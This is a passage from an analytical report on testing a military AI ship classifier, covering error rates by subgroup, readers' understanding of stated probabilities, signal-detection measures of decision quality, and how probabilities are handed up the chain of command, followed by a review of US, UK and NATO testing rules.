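| Classifier alone | Error rates stay within agreed limits for every region, season, sensor and vessel type | One group breaks the limit, however good the average |
| Reader's understanding | At least 95% of readers state a probability on the same side of every action threshold as the reported one | More than 5% end up on the wrong side of a threshold |
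| Decision | Officers using the system make less costly decisions than the officers alone or the system alone | One of the two does as well by itself |
| Whole chain | The probability, its basis and any correction reach the top | A bare label arrives, or one photograph counts as several sources |

### The classifier alone

Testers need vessels of known identity that the developers have never seen, and they should report results by region, season, sensor and type of vessel. Suppose a classifier labels 9 of 900 fishing vessels as militia in clear summer weather and 20 of 100 in winter haze. The overall false alarm rate is 2.9%, but the rate in winter haze is 20%.

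A clean result in a small group proves little. If the true false alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n vessels is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a test with 300 fishing vessels produces no false alarms, testers can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 1%. With no false alarms in only 30 vessels, that upper limit is about 10%. For a ship that meets 180 civilian vessels a day, those limits are about two and 18 false alarms a day.

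The 300 vessels must all be different. Ten photographs each of 30 boats may repeat the same mistake ten times, so the limit stays closer to 10%. Requiring zero false alarms also fails many good classifiers. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2% would pass a 300-vessel test only 55% of the time. If testers allow one false alarm, they need 473 vessels to support the same 1% limit.

Dividing the results into groups increases the number of vessels needed. Three regions, two seasons, two sensors and four types of civilian vessel make 48 combinations, so testing 300 vessels in each would take 14,400. Spreading 1,200 vessels evenly across the combinations would still give at least 300 for each region, season, sensor and type, because each vessel counts towards all four. But each combination would have only 25 vessels, and even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could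 be as high as 11%. Testers should add vessels for the combinations they have most reason to worry about, such as steel trawlers seen by infrared camera in winter haze.

A good average can hide errors on a group as rare as militia boats, as it partly did for melanoma in the skin photographs. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described the extreme case at a 2022 workshop on AI for the US Army, in which a method is right for 95% of cases overall but wrong every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of them (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence*, 2023). Testers therefore have to measure misses as well as false alarms.

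A classifier can fail under conditions that fall between the ones testers chose. It might label a trawler correctly at two miles and at four but get it wrong at three. For an aircraft, physics predicts where trouble will start, such as near the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense (2025), in a guidebook on testing AI during development, explains that machine learning mostly lacks such a theory, and that very small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and actively searching for the worst cases.

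Testers could start with a photograph of a fishing boat that the ship classifier labels correctly. They would vary the glare, distance and heading, keeping whichever change raises the militia score most, until the label changes. This search finds weaknesses but can't give an error rate, because it looks only for errors. The guidebook acknowledges that such weaknesses are hard to describe concisely to operators, which is a good reason to have the software check each contact's conditions itself.

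### What the reader understood

The simplest test of understanding is to take the report away and ask the commander what the chance was, once immediately and again after ten minutes of other work. Suppose four commanders read the report on the invented trawler, which gives a chance of 21%, and answer 20%, 5%, 50% and 9%. Their average answer is exactly 21%, even though they are off by an average of 14.5 percentage points, ignoring direction. Checking only the average answer would therefore make the report seem to have worked perfectly.

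Even that figure doesn't show which mistakes are most serious. The commander who said 50% made the largest error but would take the same action as one who said 21%: shadow the trawler and not name it. The commanders who said 5% and 9% were closer, but both would sail on, because shadowing is justified only above 10%. The test should therefore record how far each answer is from the reported figure and whether it falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

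The 50% answer could still cause trouble later. A second source with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise 50% to the 80% needed for naming, whereas raising 21% to 80% would take a ratio of about 15.

The test should use several reports, because a commander who answers "about 20%" to everything would be right on a report of about 20%. The set should include probabilities such as 4%, 37% and 78%, and some pairs of reports with the same wording but different numbers. In a combined force, the people tested should include officers who learned different national scales.

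Testers should also ask what the commander believes, because a commander might repeat 21% correctly and still think the trawler is almost certainly militia. That is legitimate if the commander has other evidence, so the tester should ask for the reason. Asking about the crew's purpose would also catch readers who turn "not determined" into "harassment".

If none of 59 readers ended up on the wrong side of a threshold, testers could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. Few navies are likely to pass at the first attempt, because even the best format in the earlier experiment on probability terms left about a third of interpretations outside the official band.

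### Whether decisions improve

The third layer compares officers working alone, the system working alone, and both together. To keep the comparison fair, half the officers can judge one set of contacts with the system and a second set without it, while the other half do the reverse.

Testers can then calculate the two numbers of signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). The hit rate is the share of militia boats that a person calls militia, and the false alarm rate is the share of civilian boats that the person calls militia. The formulas are:

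d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For a 90% hit rate z is 1.28, and for a 10% false alarm rate it is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.56 and c is 0. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of boat apart. When c, the decision criterion, is above 0, the person leans towards "civilian" and needs stronger evidence to say "militia".

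The classifier on the invented patrol ship has a much lower d′. If the crew label every contact scored above 0.6 as militia, they catch 26 of the 50 militia boats in the validation set and wrongly flag 14 of the 50 civilian ones, for a d′ of 0.63. With the cut-off at 0.8, they catch 14 and wrongly flag 6, for a d′ of 0.59. Raising the cut-off increases c from 0.27 to 0.88 but hardly changes how well the scores separate militia boats from civilian ones.

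A high d′ does not guarantee good decisions. The next figures are invented and cover decisions to publicly name boats as militia, in waters where 100 of 1,000 contacts are militia. As before, wrongly naming a civilian boat carries a penalty of 4, and failing to name a militia boat carries a penalty of 1.

| | Militia boats named | Civilian boats named | d′ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 30% | 1% | 1.80 | 106 |
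| System alone | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 96 |
| Both together | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 112 |

The officer and the system together are best at telling the boats apart, but they have the highest cost because their criterion for saying "militia" is too loose. Their cost would be lower, at 100, if they named no boats at all. If the evidence for both kinds of boat follows bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at which someone starts to say "militia" is exp(c × d′). The pair's ratio is about 8, but in these waters it should be 36. With that stricter criterion, they would name about 34% of the militia boats and 0.3% of the civilian ones, and the cost would fall to 78.

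The navy would have approved the pair if the test had reported only d′, and might have scrapped a useful system if it had reported only cost. With both numbers, the navy can see that it should keep the system and train officers to wait for stronger evidence before naming a boat. If the system alone had the lowest cost, that would be a reason to change the display or the training, but not to remove the officer, who would still have a legal duty to judge.

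The right criterion also differs between actions. In the same waters, a likelihood ratio of 1 is enough to justify shadowing, so the right c is 0. A team with 90% hits and 10% false alarms would then have a loss of 180 per 1,000 contacts, compared with 900 for shadowing either every vessel or none.

Testers should judge a decision by the probability available at the time, not by how it turned out. An officer who shadows a vessel with a 21% chance of being militia has decided correctly even if it proves to be a fishing boat.

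Small samples are a problem here too. If officers correctly identify 9 of 10 militia boats, the 95% interval for their hit rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If their false alarm rate is 10%, d′ could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.1.

At the Army workshop, Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a study in which people received more information about the situation on which an automated adviser based its suggestions. They performed better overall and got better at noticing when the adviser was wrong, but they trusted it less, so judging the design by a trust questionnaire alone would have underrated it.

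### The whole chain

To test the last layer, planners insert contacts of known probability into an exercise and record what reaches the top. To fix the probability, they could, for example, create 100 simulated trawlers that all produce the same 21% report and secretly make 21 of them militia. Observers at each desk write down the label, number, range and reasons that the next desk receives. At the end, they ask the official at the top how likely a given trawler is to be militia.

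For 90% of reports to keep the number intact through the four hand-offs from operator to ministry, each hand-off has to preserve it 97.4% of the time. Testers can check the whole chain instead of each desk. If they follow 29 reports from start to finish and the number arrives intact every time, they can be 95% confident that the chain preserves it in at least 90% of reports. If some reports fail, testers can find where in the observers' notes.

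One planted case should test repetition and another should test withdrawal. In the first, three units relay a label based on one photograph, and the headquarters passes if its estimate stays at 21% instead of rising to 59%. In the second, a drone detects nets an hour after the first message, and the testers count how many of the offices that received the original also receive the correction.

Another case should involve deception. A simulated militia boat trails a net and broadcasts the AIS identity of a real fishing boat, so the panel's figure falls to 4%. The watch passes if someone compares the broadcast identity with the name on the hull, or at least reports that the 4% depends on the net.

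The exercise also needs a case in which the classifier is confident but wrong. Suppose it gives a working trawler a militia score of 0.99 and doesn't warn that the picture is unusual. Temperature scaling lowers the score to 85%, but because 60% of contacts in the area are militia, the final probability is 90%, high enough to name the vessel publicly. The correction may be accurate for such scores on average but still wrong about this boat. The chain passes if whoever would sign the public statement gets evidence from a source other than the classifier before signing.

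Planners should use such traps sparingly. If a third of the contacts in an exercise are traps, the crew will learn to distrust a system that is usually sound. Every exercise message also needs a marking that stays attached to it, so that nobody later mistakes it for a real report.

### What official rules require

The main US rules for testing military AI under realistic conditions are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must hold back a set of data from the developers, including examples unlike the training data. They must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system, including when it leaves its normal operating conditions, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also evaluate how well people and the system work together. Much of the first three layers therefore has some basis in existing rules.

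The manual's procedures do not mention calibration or any check on the uncertainty that a system displays. The model metrics it names are accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of "militia" labels that are correct, which depends on the mix of vessels. A classifier with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a precision of 90% on a test set that is half militia, but only 50% in waters where a tenth of contacts are militia. A program that accurately reported the first figure could still mislead commanders in the second area. Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but Feigh's result shows why more confidence is not always better.

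Under *JSP 936* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, models "should" provide measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand, if necessary with different views for different people. This is weaker than the "must" that applies to defining performance targets and demonstrating them with a level of confidence that fits the risk. Training has to help users calibrate their trust and include unusual cases that force them back to working without the system. But the directive contains no method or pass mark for testing whether anyone has understood the uncertainty.

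The directive also covers part of the chain by requiring any product made with AI to be labelled as such, though readers may learn to ignore a bare label. For high-risk products, the person responsible for the decision should also have access to details of how developers built and checked the AI. This is more useful, but it is again a "should" rather than a "must". Part 2 of the directive, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, may go further, but it was not available to the public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory.

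NATO's AI strategy commits its members to six principles, which include reliability and "explainability and traceability" but not stating a degree of uncertainty. NATO (2023) announced early that year that its review board had started on a certification standard and would finish it by the end of the year. The British directive, dated November 2024, still described the board as developing it. NATO has also tested its version of Maven, an AI platform for command staffs, in exercises that included Steadfast Deterrence 2026. A general said the platform automated scripting and the opposing force's responses, but automating those tasks does not show whether commanders understand how uncertain a system's output is.

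American policy in 2026 has put speed first. The January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now known, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. It gave a new board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute, which may include much of the test manual's detail. It also called for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describing barriers in test and evaluation, among other areas, as "operational risks".

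The 30-day rule concerns general models from commercial vendors, so it would affect the language model that drafts a contact report more than the ship classifier. The test manual also doesn't cover generative AI, including language models. A chatbot like the one behind the false report on the Chinese ship could therefore arrive quickly, without the manual's tests.

The strategy's case for speed is that giving operators AI brings feedback within days, while slow testing leaves forces with old models. This argument is reasonable for software whose mistakes show up quickly, but much weaker for labeling contacts as militia, because a crew may never learn whether the label was right.

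The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders standard test methods within 120 days. It orders training on the limits of current AI, but its definitions of those four terms do not cover uncertainty or a user's understanding. The new test methods or a planned classified annex could cover both without the public knowing.

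Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing many of the old barriers but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. That is slightly too strong, since the memorandum makes named officials responsible for writing the test methods, though it makes no single office responsible for carrying out the tests.

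Staffing supports their broader complaint. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, that the department had reported 378 AI uses by February. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by that February. In a separate report on weapon testing, GAO recommended that policy require repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from the people who will use the equipment. Those changes would make the second and third layers easier to carry out.

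None of the public rules requires anyone to compare the probability stated in a report with the one the commander understood, or to check what information remains after the report has gone up the chain of command.

### Why exercises and field data fall short

People in an exercise know that something is going to happen. The watch on the *Stark* had seen months of Iraqi flights that left American ships alone, but a crew in an exercise would probably have treated the same approach as the event they were waiting for. Nobody dies if an exercise crew fires on a fishing boat, so some officers may act too readily, while others may be too cautious because an assessor is watching. A real crisis also adds fear, tiredness and calls from ministers.

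These differences could push the results either way, so an exercise is better for finding faults than for estimating how often they will happen. If people leave the number out of a report in a calm exercise, they will probably leave it out in a crisis, but they may still leave it out under pressure even if they passed it on in the exercise.

Planners can reduce one of the differences by replaying long, quiet watches on training consoles, with one militia boat somewhere in six hours of ordinary traffic. Each watch gives only one result about militia boats, so 59 results would take 354 hours.

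Records from real patrols avoid these problems but build up slowly. Suppose a ship meets 100 new contacts a month in waters where 10% are militia, and someone later establishes the true status of one militia boat in five. The ship then gains two confirmed militia boats a month. Measuring a hit rate of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 138 confirmed boats, or nearly six years of records. Showing that the classifier misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 confirmed boats with no misses, or more than 12 years. The two high-confidence lists that AMTI has published contain at most 227 boats together.

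Long before then, the developers will have updated the software and the militia will have moved to other reefs. Ten ships with the same classifier and cameras could record 138 confirmed boats in about seven months if they pooled their records. Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly argued at the workshop that programs should share their test results and post-deployment records. Radar testers can draw on 80 years of gradual change and operating experience, but AI has almost no such history.

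Simulated boats can fill some of the gaps, and the American manual provides for simulation of rare and dangerous conditions. The British directive warns that AI can respond to different features of simulated data than a person would, so simulated boats that look realistic to people may still be a poor test of the classifier. Testers would need to check that its scores on simulated boats resemble its scores on real ones.

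Ships can also pick some contacts at random to investigate thoroughly, including ones the classifier scored low. A patrol that checks only suspicious vessels will record no misses among the others, however many there were.
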